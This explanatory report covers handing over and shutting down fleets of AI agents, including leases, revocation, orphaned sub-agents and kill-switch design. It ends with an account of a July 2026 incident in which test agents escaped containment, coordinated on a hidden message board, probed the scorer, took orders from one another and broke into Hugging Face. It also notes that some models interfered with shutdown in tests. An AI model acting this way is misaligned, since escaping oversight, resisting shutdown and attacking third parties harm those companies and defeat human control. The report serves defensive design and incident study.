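On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 passenger aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. A Swiss centre in Zurich controlled this German airspace under letters of agreement between the two countries' air navigation services. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's federal air accident investigators (BFU), reconstructs the events almost second by second.

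The handover from Munich to Zurich went smoothly. Munich told the Tupolev's crew to contact Zurich, and they did so 17 seconds later. Zurich then assigned the aircraft a new identification code, which appeared on Munich's radar and confirmed that Zurich had taken control. Munich stopped watching the flight, as it was entitled to do, about four and a half minutes before the collision.

The Zurich control centre had accepted an aircraft that it could not properly look after. One controller was doing the work of several people while his colleague rested, which managers had tolerated for years. He was also guiding a delayed Airbus towards Friedrichshafen, which required a second workstation and radio frequency. Technicians were changing the computer system that night, so the visual collision warning was unavailable, but the controller did not know this. The main telephone lines to neighbouring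 centres were also off, and his seven attempts to call Friedrichshafen failed because of a fault in the backup system.

Both aircraft had a working onboard collision avoidance system, TCAS. It detects the radio signals of nearby aircraft and, if there is a risk of collision, gives the two crews coordinated instructions, one to climb and the other to descend.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
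|---|---|
| 128 | A conflict alarm goes off at the German centre in Karlsruhe |
| 116 | Karlsruhe starts trying to telephone Zurich |
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The Zurich controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his order, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledges it |
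| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller does not hear |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, but the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The crew kept descending, while the Boeing also descended, following its own TCAS instruction. The controller did not know about either instruction because the system did not send them to the ground automatically. Once he saw that the Tupolev was descending, he turned back to the Airbus, whose crew had already called him twice.

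Analysts at Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, simulated the encounter and found that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed their first TCAS instructions accurately.

### The neighbour that could not get through

Karlsruhe's controllers saw the danger more than a minute before Zurich's controller acted. They called Zurich eleven times and used the priority button, but heard a busy signal and later a ringing tone. Zurich's telephone system registered only three of the calls, all in the last 48 seconds, and the controller did not answer. The letter of agreement included a public telephone number, but the Karlsruhe controllers had no time to try it.

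Karlsruhe could also have broadcast a warning on the international emergency frequency. Its controllers did not consider this because the rules required them to coordinate any action outside their own area with the responsible controller, whom they could not reach. The BFU could not determine whether either crew was listening to that frequency.

The rule had a good purpose. If Karlsruhe had ordered the Tupolev to turn while Zurich was ordering it to descend, the crew would have had three sources of instructions instead of two. But a neighbouring control centre can provide information without taking command. A broadcast such as "Two aircraft at the same level near Überlingen, Zurich not responding" would have alerted anyone listening and left the decision to the crews. Companies that run connected fleets could likewise let anyone send a warning but restrict who may give orders.

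Such a warning must also be able to reach the receiving operator without depending on that operator's main system. Zurich's maintenance plan did not cover the loss of its direct telephone lines, and nobody had told the neighbouring centres about the work. If a company takes its agent dashboard offline for an upgrade, it should tell its suppliers beforehand and give them a phone number for someone who will answer.

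### Which order takes priority

Before the accident, ICAO's documents gave conflicting guidance on TCAS. One warned pilots never to manoeuvre against its instructions, while another described it as an aid and left the decision to the pilot. Three months after the collision, BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller gave a contrary order, unless doing so would be too dangerous. ICAO's procedures now give TCAS this priority.

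The case for following TCAS was that it had better information in the last seconds. It recalculated the danger every second, while Zurich's radar picture updated every 12 seconds. It also coordinated both aircraft, whereas the controller was talking to only one. Mixing TCAS and controller instructions was worse than consistently following either, because the crews' evasive manoeuvres then cancelled each other out.

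However, TCAS has priority only for climbs and descents, and only until the conflict is over. The pilots then return to the controller's instructions. The French purchasing company could similarly let an automatic spending stop override a manager's order to continue, until a named person lifts the stop. It would be rash to cite Überlingen as a reason to let an orchestrator overrule people more generally, because TCAS has a single measurable task and engineers can test its logic in simulations.

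The accident also raised the question of whether Germany had properly transferred its authority. Controllers in Zurich had been giving the orders, but in 2006 a court in Konstanz held the German state responsible, ruling that the task of securing the airspace had "never been effectively transferred to Switzerland", as DW's *Germany Found Responsible for 2002 Mid-Air Collision* (2006) reported. An appeal was still pending two years later, according to Expatica (2008).

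A company that hires a contractor to run its agents overnight could find itself in Germany's position, liable for what the agents buy while the contractor holds every password and gives every order. A contract between the two can settle who pays whom afterwards, but it does not bind suppliers who never signed it.

### What the standards require

NATO has had to deal with handovers between different makes of equipment, because its members want one country's control station to be able to operate another country's drone. Its standard for this, STANAG 4586, defines common messages between control stations and uncrewed aircraft. It also distinguishes five levels of access:

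1. receiving the drone's sensor data indirectly, through another station
2. receiving the data directly from the drone
3. controlling the sensors as well, such as a camera
4. flying the drone, except for launch and recovery
5. flying it throughout, including launch and recovery

A control station requests a particular level of control over a particular drone, and the reply grants or refuses it. One station can therefore operate the camera while another flies the drone, and an incoming pilot can watch the data before taking command. But a pilot can be granted control without understanding the mission or having set the levers correctly. A team using the standard would still need to match the levers on the two stations, the step that the pilot at Nogales skipped.

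For AI systems, the closest equivalent is ISO/IEC TS 8200, a technical specification on controllability published in 2024. It covers whether people can observe a system's state, how control passes from one controller to another and with what overhead, how to deal with uncertainty during the transfer, and how to verify that all this works. The overhead could include the minutes the new operator spends catching up and any work the agents have to suspend meanwhile.

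*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) concludes from this and related standards that greater autonomy in critical infrastructure is acceptable only if people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take control in time. That is a sensible test, but each system needs a specific time limit. Taking thirty seconds to intervene would have been too slow at Überlingen, but would be quick in a purchasing negotiation that lasts several days.

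ISO/IEC TS 8200 is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. It covers AI systems in general, so an operator has to work out what a transfer of control should include for a particular fleet.

Research on oversight often uses "handover" for a person taking over from a machine. Gaube and colleagues, who use the word this way, say that the person needs enough awareness of the situation to take control safely. An operator taking over from another person needs the same awareness, but the outgoing operator can explain what happened and answer questions. Gaube and colleagues also say that organisations have to assign oversight explicitly to particular people, which for a fleet means naming the next operator before the current one leaves.

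### What a fleet handover has to carry

The accidents suggest the minimum that has to pass between the French purchasing manager and the colleague in Mexico City who takes the night shift.

| Item | What the colleague needs | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and limits | The shopping list, the budget and any later changes | The agents keep following an outdated spending limit |
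| Tasks in progress | The stage each negotiation has reached | The company orders the same parts twice |
| Sub-agents | Every running agent, what started it and how to reach it | An agent carries on with nobody supervising it |
| Credentials | Working permissions of her own, and an end to the manager's | She can watch but not intervene, or both can give orders |
| Pending commitments | Offers, reservations and promises, with their deadlines | A reservation turns into a purchase overnight |
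| Known faults | Recurring errors, temporary fixes and alarms that are switched off | She takes a silent alarm as a sign that all is well |
| Behaviour without contact | What each agent will do if it cannot reach her | She relies on a fallback that makes the problem worse |
| Moment of transfer | A time that both people have acknowledged | Both of them are in command, or neither is |

Pending commitments are the easiest item to miss, because they may not appear in any list of running tasks. For example, an agent may tell a supplier that the company will confirm by midnight and then finish its work, leaving the company with a decision still to make. The handover record should therefore list commitments separately from agents.

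A written record also goes out of date while someone reads it. If the fleet takes 20 actions a minute and the colleague needs 15 minutes to read the briefing, the agents will have taken 300 more actions by the time she finishes. The manager could stop the agents from making new commitments for those 15 minutes but let them keep comparing prices. If a fleet cannot pause commitments, the system would have to highlight what has changed since the briefing began.

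The transfer could follow the air traffic sequence. The manager offers the fleet at 17:40. His colleague gets view-only access, reads back the open commitments and checks that she can see all three agents. She then accepts, and at 18:00 the system gives her the right to issue orders and removes his in a single step. Until then, he remains responsible, and she can follow events and ask questions but not change the plan, like the second controller before the boundary.

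Acceptance has to come from a person who is able to do the work. An automatic "message received" shows only that a server is running. The Zurich controller accepted the Tupolev properly but was too busy to notice the conflict in time. The colleague should therefore be able to answer "unable" without being blamed, and the company should check how many agents she is already supervising before offering her more.

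If the colleague taking over does not answer, the manager has to stay on duty or put the fleet into a holding state he prepared in advance. In that state, these agents could keep existing reservations, refuse new offers and send urgent questions to a second colleague.

The single step at 18:00 works only inside the company's systems. The marketplace and the suppliers have their own lists of who may act for the buyer, and some may not update them until the next morning. Until they do, the manager could still approve an order on the marketplace, even though he no longer controls the agents. The handover record should name each outside account he can still use, and he should agree not to use it unless his colleague asks.

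### What agent protocols carry

Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google released in 2025, covers part of the list. It lets one agent send a task to another, follow its progress and cancel it. A task record includes an identifier and a status, such as "working" or "input required", and may include messages and results. A new operator with access to these records could learn a good deal about tasks in progress and often find their goals in the messages.

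The other items are harder to recover from it. In the protocol's 2025 design, credentials travel separately from the task messages, and an agent does not have to reveal its internal state or the sub-agents it uses. A promise to a supplier is recorded only if an agent mentioned it. The protocol has a status for failed tasks, but a recurring fault that someone has worked around may not be recorded at all. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, from 2024, serves a different purpose, connecting AI applications to tools and data.

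Neither protocol's 2025 design included a standard procedure for one human operator to hand a running fleet to another. OpenAI's software kit for building agents has a "handoff", but it passes a conversation from one agent to another, and the human operator stays the same. A company can build the missing procedure on top of these tools, but a contractor or partner taking over the fleet would need to understand the company's own format.

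The OFFSET swarm experiment offers little evidence on how well such a procedure would work, because the researchers did not measure how much each commander knew when taking over from the other.

Researchers could test this directly with pairs of teams, each pair running a fleet of perhaps 20 agents, with the second team taking over from the first halfway through. Half of the second teams would get an ordinary briefing, and the other half would get the full list with a read-back. The researchers would hide three problems in each fleet: a reservation that is about to become binding, a sub-agent missing from the dashboard and an alarm that someone has switched off. They would then count how many the second team finds in time. In a comparison group, the first team would keep control throughout, to show how much of any loss came from the handover. Some handovers should take place during a fault,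 because that is when the incoming team has the most to learn and the outgoing team has the least time to explain it.

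## Stopping agents that have delegated work to other agents

An operator who takes over a fleet needs a list of its sub-agents partly because stopping the orchestrator may not stop them. Suppose the French company's purchasing fleet has grown, and the orchestrator now has five sub-agents, one for each type of part. Each of those has started four agents of its own to negotiate with individual suppliers. If the operator kills the orchestrator, 25 agents are left.

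Each of the 25 agents may be a separate program on a separate machine, with its own task and credentials, which it keeps when the orchestrator exits. The agents then become orphans, which continue to run with nobody supervising them. Reid and colleagues see orphaned sub-agents as a sign of gaps in how a company manages its agents' identities and lifecycles. The operator may not notice the orphans, because a dashboard that relies on the orchestrator's reports would show no running agents.

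Work can also continue after the agents have stopped. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists what can keep an agent's authority in effect after the agent is gone, including queued messages, timers, scheduled jobs, reservations and automatic retries. In the paper's example, an agent queues a message and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The operator then receives confirmation that the task is cancelled, revokes the agent's token and sees its process exit. The cancellation, revocation and exit are all real, but a program elsewhere can still pick up the message and turn the reservation into a purchase.

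Some AI models have interfered with shutdown in tests, so stopping an agent must not depend on its cooperation. The same rule helps with ordinary faults, since a crashed or frozen agent cannot respond to a stop command.

### Passing the order down the tree

The simplest remedy is recursive shutdown, in which the orchestrator sends a stop command to its five sub-agents and each of them passes it on to its own four. Any company that runs all the agents can build this.

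The stop order reaches an agent only if every agent above it passes the order on. If one of the five sub-agents has frozen, the four agents below it never receive the order. If the operator kills the orchestrator abruptly, it may not send the order at all. A separate program could avoid both problems by keeping a register of every agent and contacting all 25 directly, provided that no agent can start another without registering it.

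The program should also block new agents and new permissions before it stops the existing agents. Otherwise, one of the 25 could start another agent after the program has read the register, and the new agent would keep running because it was not listed.

Even when a stop order arrives, the software may report "cancelled" before all the work has stopped. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six open-source frameworks that developers use to build agents, including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK. The main tests used tiny programs with no AI model, so that only the framework's behaviour could affect the result, and recorded when each action took effect. None of the six frameworks stopped everything that an operator would expect. Some actions took effect after the framework had reported a cancellation or a timeout.

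All five frameworks that can pause for approval before an action had a similar flaw. They held the action awaiting approval but let other actions in the same step go ahead. If an agent asks its manager to approve a payment and, in the same step, emails the supplier to confirm the order, the framework holds the payment but sends the email. If the manager then rejects the payment, the company has still confirmed the order.

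When Khan connected real models to unmodified frameworks, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs, and it happened every time a model planned the two actions in parallel. On a more realistic set of tasks, however, the models made changes one at a time, so the flaw did no harm. The flaw may therefore be rare in everyday use, but an operator who has just pressed "reject" cannot tell whether it has occurred.

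Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that every action has to pass through. It blocked all the failures found in the tests and added about a millisecond to each change the agents made. A company that owns the route to its payment system or email server can install such a gate, but the gate won't stop actions that take another route.

### Letting permissions lapse

A lease is a permission that lapses unless someone renews it. The operator can end an agent's access without reaching the agent, simply by not renewing the lease. Anyone who grants access can use leases. For example, the French company can lease access to its budget, and a marketplace can lease access to its trading accounts.

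Suppose that nothing else stops the 25 orphans and that each received a new permission just before the operator killed the orchestrator. The maximum further activity is:

- with 60-minute tokens, 25 × 60 = 1,500 agent-minutes
- with 5-minute leases, 25 × 5 = 125 agent-minutes
- with 5-minute leases for 20 agents, but 60-minute tokens for a branch of five at a partner company, 20 × 5 + 5 × 60 = 400 agent-minutes

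In the last case, a fifth of the agents account for three quarters of the activity. Cutting the French company's own leases from five minutes to one would reduce the total only to 320, while persuading the partner to adopt five-minute leases would reduce it to 125.

These figures measure only time, and an agent can place a ruinous order in the first ten seconds. They also assume that agents cannot renew their own permissions. Many login systems issue a second, longer-lived token that software can exchange for new short-lived ones, so that a long task does not fail halfway through. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, notes that long-running agents need something like this. But if the 25 orphans hold these renewal tokens, they can keep working past 60 minutes. Renewal should therefore depend on something outside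 the fleet, such as a service that renews leases only while a named operator is on duty.

Short leases make the fleet depend on the service that renews them. If it fails for more than five minutes, every agent stops, including those doing useful work. The 25 agents also need 300 renewals an hour with 5-minute leases, compared with 25 with 60-minute tokens. A provider with a million agents would have to process more than 3,300 renewals a second with 5-minute leases.

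Five minutes is probably short enough for an agent that compares prices. For one that can delete a database, it would be safer to require a new permission for each deletion.

### Revoking credentials

Normally only the organisation that issued a credential can revoke it. The French company can cancel the tokens it issued, but only the marketplace can close the company's account there.

A revocation also has to reach every computer that checks the credential. Liu, Yu and Zhang tested this in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) with eight gateways, servers that check an agent's permission before passing its request to a tool. Two receivers each forwarded revocation notices to four of the gateways. The researchers then cut the connection between one receiver and its gateways and left everything else working.

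The affected receiver acknowledged and stored the notice, so the revocation appeared to the issuer to have succeeded. However, the receiver's four gateways never received the notice. In each of 30 rounds, they let through all 112 requests assigned to them, out of 225 in total, and a second run on separate machines gave the same result. When the connection worked, no request got through. The failure rate was about half because the experiment cut off half the gateways, so it does not indicate how often such faults occur. The experiment does show that an acknowledgement is poor evidence of a successful revocation.

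The researchers repeated the test with an AI agent that chose its own next steps. With the fault in place, the agent made 344 requests after the revocation, and 145 of them changed a file or a database. The researchers would call a revocation complete only when every known gateway has confirmed that it is refusing requests and a separate check has found no further changes during a set period.

Some work has already passed the gateway when the revocation arrives. For example, a payment system may check a token when it schedules a payment but not when it sends the money. Zhu and Wang simulated actions that were already scheduled when the stop came. Neither cancelling the task nor withdrawing the authority behind it prevented these actions. They failed only when the system also checked authority immediately before the action took effect. The simulation involved no real outside providers, who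 would have to agree to install that check.

### Agents with more than one principal

Revocation is harder when agents share helpers. Suppose the purchasing fleet and the company's sales department use the same agent to fill in customs forms. If the operator revokes everything below the purchasing orchestrator, the sales department loses its customs agent too, but if the operator revokes only the agents in the company's own register, a sub-agent at a partner company may keep its authority.

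*VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) proposes that an operator revoke a particular delegation instead of an agent or a whole branch. An agent would lose its authority only if no other valid chain of delegation led to it. If the purchasing fleet's delegation were revoked, the customs agent would stop working for that fleet but continue working for sales.

This rule can fail if purchasing and sales withdraw their delegations at the same moment. A system that processes the two requests separately will find another valid delegation chain each time and leave the customs agent running, so it has to consider both requests together.

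The researchers ran workflows built with LangGraph to see whether shared agents occur in practice. At least one agent had more than one parent in 13 of 25 combinations of workflow and input, and an agent was shared between organisations in eight. The sample is too small to show how common sharing is in business, but it suggests that delegation in a fleet often doesn't form a simple tree.

The rule works better for a change of plan than for an emergency. If the customs agent itself starts sending false declarations, the operator should revoke its whole identity, even though sales will be without it for a while.

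An operator can cut off one agent without affecting the others only if agents don't share credentials, since revoking a shared key cuts off every agent that uses it. *Optional Traps* (2026) describes simulated attacks by groups of agents, each with its own signed identity, on a system that contained a fake credential as bait. Any agent that used the bait lost its access immediately. In one test, the system caught three agents this way and refused their next 58 requests, while the others kept their access. In another, a legitimate agent that already had the correct key came across the bait, used it instead and was cut off. A company that revokes credentials automatically therefore needs a quick way for a person to restore them.

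### Caps, network cuts and model access

A cap limits how many agents can run at once, how many requests they can make or how much computing they can use. Cloud hosts, platforms and model providers can all impose one. A cap of ten would have kept the purchasing fleet from growing to 25 sub-agents, but it would not have stopped the ten it allowed. Caps also tend to apply per account, so a company with accounts at three hosts could run 30 agents.

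Caps can still be surprisingly effective. In one of the *Optional Traps* tests, six agents shared a single computer and averaged only about five steps in three minutes. *Optional Traps* credits those limits, rather than the security system under test, with containing the attack. Such experiments can therefore make a defence look good when the attackers are merely slow.

A cloud host or a company's network team can disconnect the agents' machines from the network, whatever the agents are doing. But the operator can then no longer see the agents or send them instructions. The agents may also resume where they stopped once the network returns, so the operator should revoke their credentials before reconnecting them.

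Cutting off access to the model is more selective. The provider can refuse the company's requests, or the company can cancel its own key, and an agent without a model cannot plan its next step. However, an ordinary script the agent has already started needs no model and will run to the end. The agent's software may also switch automatically to a second provider, a feature companies install to keep agents working through outages. Each fleet should have its own key, because if the whole company uses one, cancelling it stops the customer-service agents along with the purchasing fleet.

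### Proving who sent an agent

To revoke one agent out of 25, a company has to be able to tell it apart from the others and know on whose authority it acts. Current practice makes both difficult. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes the usual agent credential as a broad "bearer" secret, which works for anyone who holds it, like a door key. South adds that services often record an agent's actions as the user's own.

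South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a solution that extends the systems people already use to log in to websites. It has three signed tokens:

1. A user token identifies the person, exactly as in an ordinary login.
2. An agent token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations. This part draws on earlier work by Alan Chan and others on identifiers for individual instances of an agent.
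3. A delegation token connects the two. In it, the user signs a statement that this agent may do certain things until a certain time.

A supplier that receives an order can check all three with the service that vouches for the user's identity. The delegation token can also include one address where the supplier can check whether the user has revoked the token, and another where it can report what the agent did. The French company's supplier would learn that instance 14 of the purchasing agent was acting for the purchasing manager and had permission to spend up to a stated sum.

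The tokens prove that the manager delegated the task, but not that the agent understood it. The tokens also need limits that ordinary software can enforce. South and colleagues recommend that companies define permissions mainly by resource, such as which folders an agent may open, because instructions in plain language are open to interpretation. For example, the model could interpret "Do not share sensitive data" differently from the manager.

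### Narrowing permissions and checking them again

An agent that delegates should pass on only the permissions that the task requires, and never more than it has. Suppose the orchestrator has a budget of €50,000 until Friday. It gives each of its five sub-agents €10,000 until 18:00 today, and each sub-agent gives its four negotiators €2,500 each to spend with one named supplier. A negotiator that goes wrong can waste at most €2,500. If the 25 agents below the orchestrator had each inherited its full permission, they could together have spent €1.25 million.

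A shared spending limit works only if someone keeps a running total. If two copies of a negotiator agent hold the same €2,500 permission and buy from different branches of a supplier, each purchase looks valid by itself, even if together they exceed the limit. The company's payment system has to subtract the first purchase from the limit before it checks the second.

Reid and colleagues recommend rechecking authority at every privileged action, especially after a delay, a retry or a transfer between agents. A recheck would have prevented the purchase under the outdated $20,000 limit.

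Repeated checks also help with the confused deputy problem, in which an agent that lacks a permission asks an agent that has it to act on its behalf. For example, a negotiator with a €2,500 limit might ask the company's payment agent to send €8,000. Language models tend to treat requests from other agents as legitimate, so the payment agent may well comply. The payment system should therefore check the limits of both the agent that made the request and the agent that carries it out. In a variant that Reid and colleagues describe, an agent launches a new agent to do what the first is not allowed to do. Narrowed permissions prevent this, because the new agent cannot receive a permission that its creator lacks.

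The company also depends on the service that checks permissions. If that service goes down, the company must either let agents act unchecked or stop them. It could reasonably let them keep reading catalogues but not make payments.

### Logs that two companies can join

After an accident, the French company and its supplier can join their records much more easily if both log the same identifiers. Suppose the French company logs that instance 14, acting for the purchasing manager, sent order 4417 at 14:03, and the supplier logs that it received order 4417 from instance 14 at 14:03. An investigator can match the two entries with a simple search. South points out that a common token format already has a field that names the agent separately from the person it acts for.

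Each company should sign its log entries. A signature shows who wrote an entry and that nobody has altered it since, but it cannot reveal that an entry is missing. Comparing the two companies' logs can reveal a missing entry, because an order that appears in only one log needs explaining.

The comparison also matters for stopping a fleet. Zhu and Wang describe two providers that each accurately report having no work outstanding. The first reports just before sending a message, and the second reports before that message arrives. Someone reading both reports would conclude that everything has stopped, although one task is still in transit. The remedy is to match every message sent with a record that the recipient accepted it, refused it or let it expire.

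Companies may be reluctant to show a supplier their internal logs. To find agents that are still running, they would need to exchange only task numbers, times and outcomes, and could keep prices and the agents' reasoning private. Investigating why an agent misbehaved would take more information, and a contract could require both sides to keep full records for a set period.

### What A2A and MCP provide

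The two best-known agent protocols partly support stopping delegated work. Agent2Agent (A2A), which has reached version 1.0, and a July 2026 draft extension to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for long-running tasks both let a client ask for a task to be cancelled. According to Zhu and Wang, neither guarantees that the underlying work has stopped. A2A only attempts the cancellation, and under the MCP draft the task's status may reflect the request only after a delay. This design is sensible for remote work that may already be impossible to stop, but operators should not assume that a task marked "cancelled" has stopped.

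An A2A agent identifies itself by publishing an Agent Card, which *AI Identity* (2026) describes as a file at a standard web address that gives the agent's name, location, skills and login requirements. A buyer can use the card to reach a supplier's agent, but the card does not show who authorised that agent to accept a particular order.

MCP had no login system at first but later adopted OAuth 2.1, a widely used standard for giving software limited access to an account. South observed in October 2025 that OAuth covered the connection between an AI application and an MCP server, but that the server's own connection to a service such as Salesforce often relied on custom code. An operator who revokes the application's access to the server may therefore have to revoke the server's access to the service separately.

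*VERA* compares the two protocols and finds that neither defines which agents should lose authority when someone withdraws a single delegation. More broadly, South considers existing standards to work well for agents inside one company with a shared login system, but to fall short when agents work across companies or start agents of their own. *AI Identity* reports that Block, a payments company, uses a combination of existing identity standards in production for the simpler, single-company case.

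The French company could therefore give each of its own agents an identity and a short lease today. For the branch at its partner, it would need a contract that sets a maximum token lifetime, names an address for stop orders, and requires the partner to confirm that its gateways are enforcing those orders.

### Who should be able to order the stop

A company can arrange control over a fleet in three ways. In a central arrangement, one controller can stop every agent directly. In a layered one, each company or department controls its own branch and passes orders to the branches below. In a distributed one, each supplier, host or gateway can block the fleet's agents from using its services, but nobody commands the whole fleet.

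| Arrangement | Speed of stopping | Single point of failure | Danger of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | Fastest, because one order goes to all 25 agents | The controller | One stolen password or bad decision can halt the entire fleet |
| Layered | Fast within a branch, slower between companies | One controller per branch, whose failure affects only that branch and those below | Mostly limited to one branch, except at the top |
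| Distributed | Immediate at each refusing party, but a full stop takes as long as the slowest one | None for the fleet as a whole | Nobody can halt everything alone, but many parties can interrupt shared work |

Central control suits a fleet inside one company. Leases are a good backup, because they still expire if the controller breaks down. Central control is rarely available between companies, since few firms would let a customer switch off their machines. Layered control is more realistic there, but its speed depends on the links between the layers. Suppose the French company stops its own 20 agents in five seconds, and the partner's duty officer takes 30 minutes to stop the other five. The French agents run for less than two more agent-minutes in total, and the partner's run for 150. A faster controller in France would make almost no difference, whereas 5-minute leases at the partner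 would cut the 150 agent-minutes to at most 25.

A legal duty to maintain a kill switch would not settle who may use it. The risk of misuse is smaller if the switch can withdraw permissions but not grant them. Someone who steals access to such a switch can cause an expensive interruption but cannot use it to make the agents buy anything. Requiring two people to agree would make misuse harder but would delay an urgent stop. One compromise is to let any operator on duty stop the whole fleet for 15 minutes, but require a second person's agreement to extend the stop or restart the agents early.

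### Half-finished transactions

An abrupt stop can itself do damage, as it sometimes has in financial markets. Suppose each negotiator buys parts by reserving the stock, paying a deposit, booking a lorry and then confirming the order. If the operator kills a negotiator just after it pays the deposit, the company has paid a deposit on an order it never confirmed. Killing all 20 at once could leave 20 purchases at different stages.

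A well-designed stop takes the fleet to a safe state, in which it can be left unattended without the harm growing. For agents negotiating purchases, this means making no new offers and leaving each purchase either complete or fully cancelled. A safe state for one fleet may be dangerous for another. Purchasing agents can usually stop acting altogether, but agents that control the cooling in a vaccine warehouse must keep it running.

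When a step has taken effect, a compensating action can offset it. The company can ask for the deposit back, release the stock and cancel the lorry. Database designers have used this approach since the 1980s. It does not erase everything that happened. The supplier may keep a fee, and the refund may take a week. Some steps have no compensating action, such as sending an email that reveals a confidential price. Agents should take those steps last, after any check that might stop the purchase.

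If the fleet is only mistaken or slow, the operator can stop it in two stages. The system immediately blocks new purchases. It then gives each agent 60 seconds to finish or reverse any purchase in progress before revoking that agent's credentials. For 25 agents, this allows at most 25 more agent-minutes of activity.

If the agents are doing harm, the operator should not trust them with the clean-up. A separate program can do it, with permission only to cancel orders and request refunds. It would have to work from the log, so each agent's gateway should record a step before the agent takes it. Otherwise, a payment made just before the agents are stopped might be missing from the company's own records. The program can also make mistakes, such as cancelling an order that a person had approved, so somebody should review its largest cancellations.

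Restarting an agent can repeat actions it has already taken. Khan found that when LangGraph resumes after a pause, it runs the interrupted step again from the beginning, so any action the step took before the pause happens twice. LangGraph's documentation mentions this. Three of the other frameworks kept track of completed work instead. A company can guard against duplicate orders by giving each order a unique number and asking suppliers to reject repeats.

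Unique order numbers do not prevent duplicate orders if the old fleet is still running, because the new agents would give their orders new numbers. If the company restarts ten minutes after killing the orchestrator, and the orphans hold 60-minute tokens, two sets of negotiators may buy the same parts. The operator therefore needs to know whether the first fleet has stopped. Zhu and Wang's protocol gives one of three answers: the old authority can have no further effect, it still can, or nobody can tell. Silence from a provider never counts as a stop, however long it lasts. They also prove that no outside observer can be sure whether work has stopped at a provider that neither lists nor blocks its remaining work. For such a provider, the company can wait until every permission and reservation must have expired, or restart the fleet without that provider.

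## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Hugging Face could see the attack but could not tell who was behind it, and OpenAI, which had the agents' logs, did not realise that the agents were attacking another company. The two companies did not work out that they were investigating the same event until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. US guidance of October 2026 calls such events control incidents.

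Most of what is publicly known about the human response comes from the two companies. The main accounts are Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, and a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August after hiring the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, examined the agents' behaviour from inside OpenAI's offices. Their findings appear in Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Their remit did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident, so they did not check its account of who knew what and when.

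### About 1,200 agents and a message board

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. To measure the models' full ability, it had turned off, for the test, some of the safeguards that its commercial products use. The test launched tens of thousands of agents, and OpenAI intended each to work alone.

According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through an improvised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

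Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 (22%) of the test's 898 tasks, but those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. By then the agents could already produce the correct answers, but their written reasoning showed that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained those answers. OpenAI had not installed such a check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

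One agent on the message board also came to act as something like an orchestrator, though nobody at OpenAI had appointed it. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all the work assignments on the board, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to it. Since OpenAI had not set up this delegation, it had no register of which agents were working for which, and stopping this agent would have left the others running.

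Agents also took orders from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, describes an agent that paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems because it had reasoned that this was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first continued as if it had permission, although neither had any authority over Hugging Face. Other agents declined to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

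### Warnings before the attack

People at OpenAI had several chances to intervene. The times in the table are in UTC.

| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Left notes for one another on an internal server | OpenAI records no response |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through that server | Around this time, an OpenAI team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access |
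| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights on the server | Staff investigated an alert and advised that the test could continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | OpenAI opened a security incident and took the server offline |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
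| 16–17 July | Had turned back to OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI asked whether its data was affected |
| 19 July | Gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI received an alert at 12:03 and began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20–21 July | Lost access as OpenAI shut the tests down | The companies compared evidence, and OpenAI disclosed its role |

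The earliest messages were innocuous. On 12 May, an agent in a training run could not find a file it needed. It left a note on a server that supplied the agents with software packages, asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began to add their own.

The alert of 27 June was more serious. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the run. The alert was hard to judge, probably in part because agents in a hacking test are supposed to produce traffic that looks like hacking. An alert is therefore weak evidence that they have gone beyond the test, and somebody has to compare what they are doing with what the test allows.

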